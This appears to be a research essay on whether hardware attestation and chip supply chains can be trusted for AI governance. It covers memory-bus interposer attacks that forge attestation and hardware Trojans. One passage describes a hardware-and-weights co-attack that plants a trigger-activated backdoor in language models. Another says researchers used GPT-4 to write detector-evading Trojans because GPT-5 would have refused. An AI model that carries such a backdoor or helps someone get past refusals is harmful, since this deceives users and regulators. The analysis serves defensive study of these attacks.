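*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented a device that makes chosen writes to DDR5 memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The parts cost $159, excluding labour and research. An attacker who controls the host's operating system and startup firmware needs one brief visit to install the device and can do the rest through software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that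 this was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading data from it.

The damage DDRop can do depends on how the owner has configured TDX. In the default mode, called logical integrity, the researchers could read another customer's protected memory. They could also switch that customer's virtual machine into debug mode (each attempt had a 50% chance of success), copy its memory, and put everything back so that its attestation looked normal. TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode blocks both attacks.

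Neither mode stopped the researchers from falsifying the attestation of their own virtual machine. They started one that contained a backdoor, then overwrote its launch measurement (a hash of its initial contents) with that of a legitimate one. TDX then produced a valid report containing the false measurement.

This matters most for a developer's claims about its own models, because a dishonest developer doesn't need to spy on another customer. With DDRop, a developer could run a program that signs any hash it is given and have that program attest as the approved training software. The resulting record would be false even though its checkpoints, dates and signatures were all consistent.

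### Encryption without freshness

These attacks work because the memory encryption on servers lacks a property called freshness, which is a guarantee that memory holds the latest value the processor wrote there. In simplified form, the processor stores

c = E(K, a, d)

where K is a secret key, a is the address in memory, d is the data and c is the encrypted result. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, c is the same both times. An eavesdropper can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them. TEE.fail did this while the processor was signing a report, and pieced together the key from the pattern.

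Old ciphertext also remains valid, a weakness that DDRop uses. Suppose the processor stores a 5 and later tries to replace it with a 7. If an attacker blocks the second write, the encrypted 5 is still there and decrypts correctly, so the processor uses the wrong number.

A version number n that increases with every write would help with both problems:

c = E(K, a, n, d)

The same data would now look different each time. If the processor also stored a check value that covered n, it could detect that an old c had the wrong version. NVIDIA already does something similar for data travelling between the host and the GPU. The company says each end of the connection counts the messages, so a replayed message fails. Counting is easy there because messages arrive in order and each end needs only a counter or two, but memory needs a separate count for every location.

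If each 64-byte block of a terabyte of memory had an 8-byte version number, the numbers, about 17 billion of them, would take up 128 gigabytes and wouldn't fit inside the processor. If they were in ordinary memory, an attacker could restore an old number together with the old data. To prevent this, the processor could arrange the numbers in a tree of hashes and keep only the root inside itself. With eight branches at each point, the tree would have 12 levels, and reading one block could mean checking several of them.

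Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, had stronger protection but covered only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up some of that protection to cover a terabyte on servers. They also report that Intel told them no update to the processor's microcode, its lowest-level instructions, can change how the processor encrypts memory. Existing processors will therefore stay vulnerable for as long as people use them.

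A nonce doesn't solve this problem, because it can't show that the memory from which the processor read the measurement was up to date.

An owner may not have to open the case, since *Mior* (2026), an attack on SEV-SNP, uses only software. A malicious host interferes with the setup of AMD's memory protection and can then read a customer's memory or forge valid attestation reports. Makers can often block software attacks with an update, and verifiers can then refuse machines that haven't installed it. Verifiers can't do this against an interposer, because the newest firmware is just as vulnerable as the old.

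### Why one stolen key matters elsewhere

A verifier checks a signature and a certificate chain but never inspects the machine itself. Someone who extracts a key from a processor in a garage can use it to sign reports for a thousand servers that don't exist, or for one real server that runs software other than what the report describes.

Systems that share secrets between machines are especially exposed, because one compromised processor can reveal data that all the others are supposed to protect. Secret Network, a blockchain, relies on a master key that all its validating computers hold inside SGX. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, recounts how the WireTap researchers joined Secret Network's test network with a forged report and received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

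If a developer encrypts its model weights and releases the decryption key to any server that passes attestation, a thief needs only one forged report to get the weights. Revoking the processor's certificate afterward would stop further key releases but would not undo the theft.

Customers of legitimate servers can also be affected. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on connections that combine encryption with attestation. An attacker could divert a connection meant for a legitimate server to a compromised one without the customer noticing. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

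Revocation works well once the maker knows which key has leaked, but a forged report looks the same as a genuine one, so the maker may never find out. A verification service might notice one processor apparently working in several countries at once, but a careful thief would use the key less often to avoid detection.

A dishonest owner can also repeat the attack on another processor. The maker could revoke every vulnerable processor, but that would cut off most of the servers that use confidential computing, including those in well-guarded data centres. The NVIDIA part of TEE.fail also leaked no GPU key that could be revoked.

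Revocation also casts doubt on old records. If an auditor learns in June that a server's key has leaked, the server's reports from March may be forged. A public log can prove that a report existed in March, but this helps only if the auditor knows that the key leaked after the report was logged.

### What the mining cards show

These attacks involved false reports, but owners have also removed limits that NVIDIA built into its hardware. In 2021 NVIDIA released the CMP 170HX, a card for mining cryptocurrency. It contains the same chip as the A100, but NVIDIA restricted its speed and, in the most common version, left only 8 gigabytes of memory usable.

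In *FACEB13D exploit*, a conference talk in September, Krohn (2026) described how to unlock 64 gigabytes of memory and the full computing power of Nvidia's CMP 170HX mining card. Krohn's team had tried the card's firmware on an early sample of the A100 and concluded that the card's limits came from the firmware, not from fuses or defects in the chip. The change needs no soldering and the owner can reverse it, according to Popular AI's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (2026). The card costs $250, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*.

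In November, the hardware researcher Kate (2026) went further and permanently altered the chip's one-time fuses, as described in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*. The modified cards had 80 gigabytes of memory and ran about 1.2 times as fast as a retail A100, because they had 120 to 126 working cores and NVIDIA enables only 108 on an A100. Ernicke, in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*, reports that nine of the ten cards examined gave the full 80 gigabytes, and Popular AI says other owners have repeated the result. So the firmware had restricted most of the card's capacity and the fuses the rest.

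Neither researcher describes stealing an identity key or forging an attestation report. The chip is also from the Ampere generation, and NVIDIA introduced attestation for confidential computing with the later Hopper generation. An H100, which is a Hopper chip, measures its security fuses, so a similar change to one might show up as a mismatch.

The mining cards still show a risk in regulating chips by type. A government might allow exports of a slower version of an accelerator on the assumption that the buyer can't make it faster. An inspector who counts a CMP 170HX as an 8-gigabyte mining card could be wrong by a factor of ten. The owner could also remove the reversible change before the inspection and put it back afterwards. The rounding in the card's outputs might not distinguish the card from an A100, because the two have the same arithmetic circuits. The factory also burns each accelerator's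 identity key into fuses on the assumption that nobody can set them later. Kate's result makes that assumption look less safe, though it doesn't show that an owner can copy or replace such a key.

### "Out of scope"

The processor makers do not dispute that the memory attacks work. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement on the day of the disclosure, says that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" for such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, and refers to a technical paper that had already excluded them.

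NVIDIA's white paper on secure AI puts "basic physical attacks" in scope and "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. The basic kind includes interposers on DDR memory and on PCIe, the connection between the host and the GPU. NVIDIA can protect the PCIe connection with its own encryption, but the paper says the processor makers protect the host's memory. Those makers exclude memory interposers from their own scope. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's paper could reasonably expect protection against memory interposers, which nobody provides.

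The unencrypted traffic between Hopper GPUs leaves a similar gap. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attacker could compromise this traffic, but says the connection is proprietary and the equipment to read it may be hard to get. That may be true for now, but Chuang and colleagues built equipment for DDR5 for under $1,000 when people had thought it unobtainable. NVIDIA encrypts the traffic between GPUs in Blackwell's multi-GPU mode.

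For a customer of a large cloud company, "out of scope" is often a reasonable answer. The essay by the Ritual employee points out that Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control. An attacker would have to get a device past all of these and install it on the right server without being seen. The cloud company also has a business to lose. The customer still has to trust the company's physical security, but attestation reduces the number of staff who could do harm.

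De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, and that a rogue technician may need only minutes. They also mention devices planted during shipping and government-compelled access. These are serious risks for valuable data, although an operator can reduce them by inspecting servers on arrival and never letting one person work on them alone.

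The vendors' answer, that physical attacks are out of scope, fails when the machine's owner is the one making the claim. For a regulator, it amounts to saying that the technology wasn't built to check an owner's claims. A developer that wants to hide a training run controls the guards, the cameras and the visitor log. It can spend months on the attack instead of minutes, practise on spare servers and hire experts.

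### Protecting a machine from its owner

Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building physical protection for the back of the chip into the silicon. This appears to be for Versal Gen 2, a family of chips whose circuits the customer can configure, and not for AMD's AI accelerators. Such protection helps against someone who probes the chip itself, but it would not stop an interposer, which never touches the inside of the processor.

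Researchers at the Trustless TEE Initiative want to avoid storing a key at all. Their signing chip would regenerate its key from tiny physical variations in the silicon, which probing the chip would tend to destroy. The Ritual employee's essay describes this as a four-year programme and a full processor as further away. Server processors with memory encryption that guarantees freshness would remove the weakness behind TEE.fail and DDRop, but Chuang and colleagues say that doing this for large memories needs more research.

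Sealing the machine is a more familiar approach. Banks keep important keys in hardware security modules, small sealed computers with sensors that erase the keys if someone tries to break in. An AI server would be harder to seal because the enclosure would need large openings for cooling and cables, and technicians would have to open it for repairs. Faulty GPUs stopped Meta's Llama 3 training run nearly three times a day. If half of those faults had required opening a case, someone would have had to witness a repair and reseal a server more than once a day.

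Cameras and visiting inspectors could watch the seals. This might work for a treaty between states that already accept inspections, but a cloud company would probably resist letting outsiders into its data centres, and a camera is of little use if the owner controls the recording.

Other proposals tie a processor to a known site. After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began to accept only processors on an approved list or in a recognised cloud, so a key stolen from any other processor would no longer be enough to join. Intel has published a standard way to do this, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. If the owner resets the processor, it gets a new identity and the old endorsement stops working, so an honest operator can recover from a suspected key theft.

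When *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared in 2026, Intel had not released the tools for this, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD. Microsoft and Amazon already signed attestations in a way that showed they came from their clouds, but Google did not do this for its ordinary TDX machines. According to the essay, running Google's published firmware on a private server could produce an attestation that looked exactly like one from Google's data centre.

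A signature from the operator helps a customer who trusts the operator and fears impostors, but not a regulator who distrusts the operator, since a developer would endorse its own tampered servers. The Proof of Cloud project comes closer to what a regulator needs, because outside witnesses confirm where a processor is. So far only this manual stage is running, and checking processors one at a time would be slow for a cluster of thousands. The witnesses also can't tell what happens after they leave, and someone can install a DDRop device in minutes. Measuring the delay of a signed reply doesn't solve this either, because a tampered server at an approved site replies as quickly as an untampered one.

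Petrie and Aarne's 2025 report proposes a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each accelerator would have a guarantee processor, a separate chip that monitors how the accelerator is used and checks that use against agreed rules. A secure enclosure around both would resist tampering. The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties could change the rules without replacing the hardware. For example, the rules might at first only require recording the amount of computation, and later also limit the size of a training run.

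The options in the report range from new firmware for existing chips to custom hardware. Petrie and Aarne concentrate on a design they call the Interlock, in which the guarantee processor can directly access the data entering and leaving the accelerator. It could then monitor the accelerator without relying on information from the host. If it also kept its keys and records inside the enclosure, an interposer on the host's memory would not reach them. Both sides in a dispute could examine the guarantee processor's design, which would be much simpler than an accelerator's.

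The main objection is that the whole scheme depends on the enclosure. An owner could buy several units, take them apart in a laboratory and look for a way of defeating the enclosure that works on other units. The mining cards suggest that hobbyists would try this too if the guarantee processor limited what they could do with their hardware. Inspectors would therefore have to open a random sample of units from time to time. Petrie and Aarne thought some version could be in use by 2027, but the Interlock still appears to be a proposal.

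The Ritual employee observes in the essay that adding operators makes a secret less safe, because any of them could leak it, but makes a result more reliable, because a single honest one can expose a false answer. This gives regulators an advantage that customers with secrets don't have, since most provenance questions are about whether a record is true. An auditor who reruns part of a training run on independent machines doesn't need the developer's processor to keep its key safe.

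The table compares what different adversaries can do against the evidence, assuming that the chipmaker is honest and that nobody has extracted a GPU's own key. None of these attacks extracted one.

| Adversary | Evidence that survives | Evidence that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attacker with no control of the host | Processor and GPU reports, signed training records | Records signed after a break-in to the attested software |
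| Cloud administrator who controls the host's software | The same, if the processor has no unpatched flaw | SEV-SNP reports from machines vulnerable to Mior |
| Technician with a few minutes at the server | GPU's report of its identity and firmware, the site's access logs and cameras | Processor reports, and claims about which machine used the GPU |
| Outsider with a key from someone else's processor | Approved lists of processors, if that processor isn't on them | Any check that accepts every valid processor |
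| Seller of a modified card | Tests of its real memory and speed | Label, model name and stated limits |
| Owner with unlimited access | Reruns on independent machines, custody records held by others | Processor reports, training records signed on the host, location checks that use its keys |
| Owner of a sealed and inspected server | Device reports made while the seal was intact | Reports made after an undetected opening |

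## Can the chip maker be checked?

When an H100 passes attestation, the customer learns that NVIDIA's certificates, firmware signatures and reference values agree with one another. This check can't reveal whether the chip maker is dishonest, its factory has altered the chips without its knowledge, or its signing keys have leaked.

### Where a chip can change

A chip starts as register-transfer-level (RTL) code, in which engineers describe how data should move through the circuit. Software turns the code into a network of logic gates and then into a layout, a layered picture of every transistor and wire. NVIDIA sends its layouts to foundries, mainly the Taiwanese company TSMC, which print them onto silicon.

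At the design stage, a rogue engineer could add a hardware Trojan to the code, or a ready-made block from another company could contain one. At the foundry, someone could edit the layout file or the masks, which are the stencils for printing each layer. Packaging and testing the finished dies can give as many as ten parties access to the chip, according to *ZTEE*, an essay by the blockchain research company Flashbots. Whoever assembles the board can add or swap a component. Someone can also tamper with the server in transit. Documents that the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014 describe staff of the US National Security Agency intercepting network equipment, adding surveillance tools and resealing the boxes.

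Attestation can't reveal a changed circuit because a chip can't hash its own transistors. An H100 with a Trojan would load NVIDIA's real firmware, calculate the right hashes and sign them with its real key. The Trojan could even be in the processor that writes the report. The GPU's report also doesn't cover extra components on the board.

A dishonest factory might be able to forge a chip's reports without altering the chip. Some makers generate each chip's secret key on an outside machine and then burn it into the chip, so whoever runs that machine can keep a copy and use it to forge reports. Unlike a Trojan, a copied key leaves no physical trace. Flashbots therefore wants chips to generate their own keys from electrical noise, preferably after delivery, when fewer people have access to them.

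### Trojans that researchers have built

Factories make transistors by adding small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) changed the dopants in existing transistors without adding or moving a wire. One of their targets was a random number generator based on Intel's design for its Ivy Bridge processors. Every wiring layer of the altered circuit looks right, even beside a chip known to be good, but someone who knows about the change can guess the circuit's output much more easily, so keys made from that output would be weak.

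An attacker making changes like this can only modify existing circuits, so it is hard to keep the changes dormant until a chosen moment, and ordinary testing is more likely to expose them.

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a hardware Trojan whose trigger needs as little as one extra gate. Each time a chosen wire switches, a tiny capacitor takes some charge from it. The charge leaks away, so the capacitor stays nearly empty while normal software runs. A program written for the attack fills the capacitor by switching the wire very rapidly, and the circuit then changes the bit that gives a program administrator rights. The team had a small open-source processor fabricated with this Trojan inside. The attack worked, and a varied set of ordinary test programs didn't set it off.

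Reviewing the processor's RTL would not have revealed the Trojan, because the team added it to the finished layout. But the team also knew what each wire did. A foundry employee with the layout of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors and no public design, would have to work that out before adding a Trojan.

Other researchers have designed Trojans specifically for AI chips. *HAMLOCK* (2025) split an attack on an image classifier between the model and the hardware, and *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to language models. A malicious supplier edits the model's weights so that a trigger phrase produces a faint internal pattern. A small circuit in the accelerator detects the pattern and activates a response hidden in the weights. The edited model behaves normally on hardware without the circuit.

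Across three models and three tasks, the attack succeeded up to 99.5% of the time when the trigger was in the prompt. It also worked when the model wrote the trigger itself, so a filter on users' prompts would not have stopped it. It evaded the checks on the model and the automated checks on the chip's design, but the team did not try physical tests of a finished chip.

The attack assumes a supplier who handles both the weights and the chip design. This happens with specialised chips for devices such as robots, but NVIDIA doesn't normally see the weights that its data-centre customers run. Rerunning a request that triggered the attack on trusted hardware would also expose it, but a random check would rarely include such a request.

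### Finding changes with a microscope

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports the best public test of whether inspectors can find such changes. The team used four real chips from progressively smaller manufacturing processes, which are named by a nominal size in nanometres. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that Moos altered the design files because adding Trojans to finished chips was impossible. The rest of the team then had to find where the chips differed from the design files, without knowing what to look for.

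They ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. This layer consists of standard cells, ready-made blocks that each do a simple job such as inverting a bit. Software aligned the images with the design and compared the two cell by cell.

Each chip differed from its design in ten places. In four, the chip had a logic cell where the design showed only filler, and in the other six, the two had different logic cells. The team found all 16 differences of the first kind. The table shows the team's results for the second kind alongside those from *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the same images.

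| Process | Cells on chip | Microscope time | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

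With filler cells included, the 2023 team found 37 of the 40 differences and had 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to check by eye. Many of the false alarms came from dust and debris.

The newer method compares the positions of vias, the small vertical connections that show up as bright dots. To score how alike two types of cell are, Dorschel and colleagues line them up and calculate

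similarity = (vias with a match in the other cell) / (all vias in both cells)

If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 have a match, the similarity is 0.75. The method did badly on the 65 nm chip because it misclassified bright flaws in the images as vias. The older method, which compares whole pictures, worked better on that chip, so inspectors would benefit from using both.

This test replaced cells at random, but an attacker would swap cells that look alike, so a perfect score is only limited reassurance. In all four chips, Dorschel and colleagues found cells that do different jobs but look almost or exactly the same in these images. The 28 nm chip had five pairs with identical via patterns. In four of those pairs, one cell passes a bit on unchanged and the other inverts it.

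They used these pairs to design a backdoor for a small processor. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, gave every program full access to the machine. They simulated the modified processor but did not have it made. This Trojan would be easy to notice in use, since any program that tried to read protected memory would succeed. A version that waited for a trigger would need many more swaps.

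The remedy adds little to a chip's area or power use. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine cell types in the five identical pairs from their 28 nm design, its area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble its neighbours. Excluding the cells doesn't help with chips already built.

### From a test chip to an H100

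The 28 nm images covered 0.962 square millimetres and took about 36 hours. An H100 die measures 814 square millimetres. At the same rate, one microscope would need

814 / 0.962 × 36 ≈ 30,500 hours

or about three and a half years. The H100's transistors are also several generations smaller, so inspectors would need finer images and more time. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as processes shrink, although they base this on a single 28 nm chip. Faster microscopes would help, as would imaging only the parts that handle keys and permissions.

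The inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample, and no chip that the customer uses has been inspected. Suppose a buyer has 10,000 accelerators and sends 50 to the laboratory. If 1% are altered, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 40%, by the same formula as for checking a provider's answers. If only one is altered, the chance is 0.5%, and the buyer would have to destroy 5,000 accelerators to raise it to 50%.

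These figures also assume that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. The 40% falls to about 22% if the laboratory misses half of them, and to zero if the attacker used two cells that look identical.

Sampling works much better against a change to the masks, because it affects every chip printed from them. Inspecting one chip could be enough if the change is visible. An attacker who wants to reach a single customer would therefore do better to copy a key or tamper with a board. X-ray imaging can be used to inspect a chip without destroying it, but the necessary resolution requires a particle accelerator.

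Customers can't use the microscope images to check NVIDIA, because the images are useful only in comparison with a trustworthy design, and NVIDIA's layouts are secret. Flashbots explains that even a willing designer usually can't publish a layout, because it would reveal details of the foundry's process that the designer has agreed to keep confidential. NVIDIA itself could use imaging to check TSMC. Customers could compare several H100s with one another, but this wouldn't reveal a Trojan that all of them had.

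### AI-assisted design review

A customer who did get access to the RTL could look for Trojans before the chip is made. In *VeriChat* (2026), Saha, Hasan and colleagues tested an AI assistant for this by hiding a Trojan in a small encryption circuit. When three particular bytes arrived in a row, which happens by chance about once in 17 million tries, the circuit leaked its secret key one bit at a time through a status signal.

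The assistant checked the code and noticed that the circuit had more memory elements than it needed. It then wrote a simulation that reproduced the leak, and used a formal verification tool to prove that the leak was possible. The result is encouraging, but the same team planted the Trojan and built the assistant. Success on one small circuit is also weak evidence that the method would work on a whole accelerator. The study's headline score of 87.73% measures how closely the assistant's written answers follow its sources, not how many Trojans it finds.

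AI can help the attacker too. In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write Trojans, run them past an automated detector and revise the ones it caught. They used GPT-4 instead of GPT-5 because GPT-5 would have refused the task. Up to 68.75% of the Trojans evaded detection. The team then built a better detector, which raised the detection rate on the hardest cases from 0% to 60%. *TrojanLoC* (2025) provides a larger training set for such detectors, with more than 17,000 designs, and tries to identify the suspicious lines of code.

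These tools mainly help a company like NVIDIA check blocks it buys from others. Customers rarely see the RTL, and a Trojan added to the layout, as in *A2*, never appears in the RTL.

### 1,042 unexplained fields

Firmware is easier to examine than transistors, but NVIDIA publishes little about what its firmware and control registers do. A control register is a small storage location through which software configures a chip or reads its status. In confidential-computing mode, the H100 is supposed to hide most of these registers from the host.

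Gu and colleagues, mostly at IBM Research, tested this on two H100s, one in ordinary mode and one in protected mode. Their program read the whole 16-megabyte region through which the host reaches the registers, four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. In protected mode, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, so the barrier was working, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA has no public documentation for the registers, although its open-source driver code mentions a few. Gu and colleagues called on NVIDIA to explain what the exposed fields do and why the host needs them.

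These fields aren't evidence of a backdoor. The host has to manage the GPU even when it can't see the customer's data, and may need to read things like temperature. The test only read the fields, so it doesn't show which ones the host can change.

Attackers have exploited undocumented registers elsewhere. In December 2023, Kaspersky described an attack on iPhones, including those of its own staff, that used hardware registers Apple had never documented to bypass the phone's memory protection. Outsiders could find the registers but could not tell why they existed, and Kaspersky guessed that Apple's engineers had left them there for testing. Russia's security service had accused Apple of helping American intelligence, which Apple denied.

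### When signing keys leak

An honest maker can still lose control of its keys. In February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and later leaked two of the company's certificates for signing Windows drivers, along with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used the certificates to make malware look like NVIDIA's software. The leaked keys weren't for signing GPU firmware.

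After a 2023 theft from the computer maker MSI, the security company Binarly found firmware-signing keys for 57 products in the leaked files, along with keys for Intel Boot Guard, a form of secure boot, for 116 products. Boot Guard relies on a value that the manufacturer burns permanently into the machine, so an update can't replace a leaked key. Intel pointed out that MSI had generated the keys itself.

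Attackers can sometimes get a private key without breaking in. In 2024 Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models had shipped with a test key from the firmware company American Megatrends that was never meant for use outside the laboratory. The key's label included the words "DO NOT TRUST", and someone had already posted the private half of one such key online.

The damage from a stolen key depends on what the key signs. An attacker with the key that signs GPU firmware could get malicious firmware past secure boot, but attestation would still detect it because its hash would match no reference value. An attacker who also had the key that signs reference manifests could publish a matching value. The key that certifies new devices would be the most valuable, because its holder could create fake accelerators that pass every check. If NVIDIA revoked that key's certificate after a theft,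 it would have to replace the certificates of honest customers who depend on the same key.

### The Supermicro report

In the best-known allegation of tampering during manufacture, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in October 2018 that Chinese military agents had arranged for factories to add a tiny chip to motherboards for Supermicro, an American server maker. The magazine said the chips worked through the management controller and had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. It cited 17 unnamed people.

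Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. An outside firm tested boards for Supermicro and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its report. In 2021 it published a longer article that cited more than 50 people and described American investigations going back years, and Supermicro rejected that article too.

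Nobody has publicly produced an altered board. If almost 30 companies had received them, one would very likely have surfaced in eight years, because any security laboratory would have been glad to publish the photographs. A smaller operation against a few servers would be much harder to rule out. The technique is feasible. In December 2018, the researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated how a small implant on a Supermicro board could alter the management controller's firmware as the controller read it. The next year, another researcher, Monta Elkins, added a chip to a Cisco firewall with tools that cost less than $200.

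Installing malicious firmware is simpler than bribing a factory, and there is better evidence that it can be done. In 2025 Binarly showed how an attacker with administrator access to the management controller on some Supermicro servers could get it to accept malicious firmware as genuine. One of the flaws it found let an attacker bypass Supermicro's fix for an earlier problem that NVIDIA's security team had reported.

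### China and the H20

The H20 is a slower accelerator that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with American export rules. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after NVIDIA said it would resume sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited American politicians' calls for tracking in exported chips. It also said that American experts, whom it did not name, considered NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown mature. It published no technical evidence.

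NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches or spyware either, and should not have them. He argued that hackers and hostile states would eventually find any secret access. He cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that had built-in government access and turned out to have security flaws.

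The dispute affected sales whether or not the allegation was true. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another NVIDIA chip for the Chinese market. China also wants its companies to buy domestic accelerators, so these instructions aren't good evidence that its engineers had found anything.

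NVIDIA's denial is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it while the design and most of the firmware are secret. NVIDIA also signs the firmware, so even without a secret circuit it could release an update that stops a chip from working or reports its location. A Chinese owner could refuse the update or keep the machine off the internet, but would then miss security fixes.

American policy has since made the suspicion easier to understand. In August 2025, Reuters reported that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of servers with NVIDIA and AMD chips to catch smugglers. The Chip Security Act could also require some form of check on exported chips. If that check is built into the chip, NVIDIA would have to convince Chinese customers that a function they know about does only what the law requires.

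### Ways to rely less on the maker

One way to make the chip maker easier to check is to publish the design of the root of trust. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra, a small security block that designers can build into a larger chip. It measures firmware, holds the chip's identity and signs reports, and anyone can read its RTL and firmware. After delivery, an owner can also add random data from which Caliptra derives a second identity. A factory that had copied the chip's original secret could not work out this second identity.

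OpenTitan, which Google started with partners in 2019, is an open design for a root of trust that can also be built as a separate chip. Flashbots calls it only partly open because its layout is secret. Reviewers can look for mistakes in the OpenTitan and Caliptra designs, but they can't tell from published code whether the foundry made the same circuit. Caliptra covers only a small part of an accelerator, and the circuits that do the arithmetic and move the data remain closed.

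Published firmware needs a similar link between the code and the product. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. A customer could then compile the firmware, hash the file and compare the result with the measurement in an attestation report, without trusting the maker's reference value.

From 2010, a centre in Britain that Huawei paid for and British intelligence oversaw examined the company's telecommunications equipment. Its staff could read the source code, but its oversight board reported in 2018 and 2019 that they couldn't reliably show that British networks ran this code, because Huawei's build process wasn't repeatable. The centre found many security flaws but no proof of deliberate backdoors. No country has a comparable public arrangement for NVIDIA's accelerators.

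A company that can't publish its code could show it to outside reviewers. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, has run such a programme since 2023. Approved laboratories examine a product's firmware and publish a short signed report that includes the firmware's hash. The customer has to trust the laboratory, but no longer has to rely on the maker's word alone.

Independent verifiers such as Intel's service still depend on NVIDIA's reference values. If verifiers accepted only manifests published in a public log, NVIDIA could not secretly approve special firmware for one customer's machines. This would help if a government ordered NVIDIA to do so, but it would not reveal a backdoor in the firmware that everybody uses.

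A customer could also run the same work on accelerators from two makers and compare the answers, allowing for rounding differences. This would expose a Trojan present in only one of them if it changed one of the compared answers, but not if it only leaked data. The two accelerators may be less independent than they appear, however, because TSMC fabricates accelerators for NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, and the makers buy their high-bandwidth memory from the same three companies.

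NVIDIA's commercial interest is a reasonable argument that it wouldn't install a backdoor. China provided about 13% of its revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and proof of a backdoor would drive away customers far beyond China. But the same argument would have applied to Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. In 2020, journalists revealed that American and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and weakened many of its products. Customers kept buying them for decades because they didn't know about the secret ownership or the weakened encryption.

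States that distrust each other would want more assurance than a company's incentives provide. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a guarantee processor for international agreements would have to be fully open source, with a supply chain that all sides could monitor. Flashbots notes that the most advanced process with openly published design rules is 130 nm, which is far too slow for AI but could be adequate for checking signatures and keeping records. Inspectors can also photograph circuits of that size much more easily than those of an H100. But the larger features would also make it easier for an owner to probe the chip for its keys, so the chip would depend even more on a sealed enclosure.
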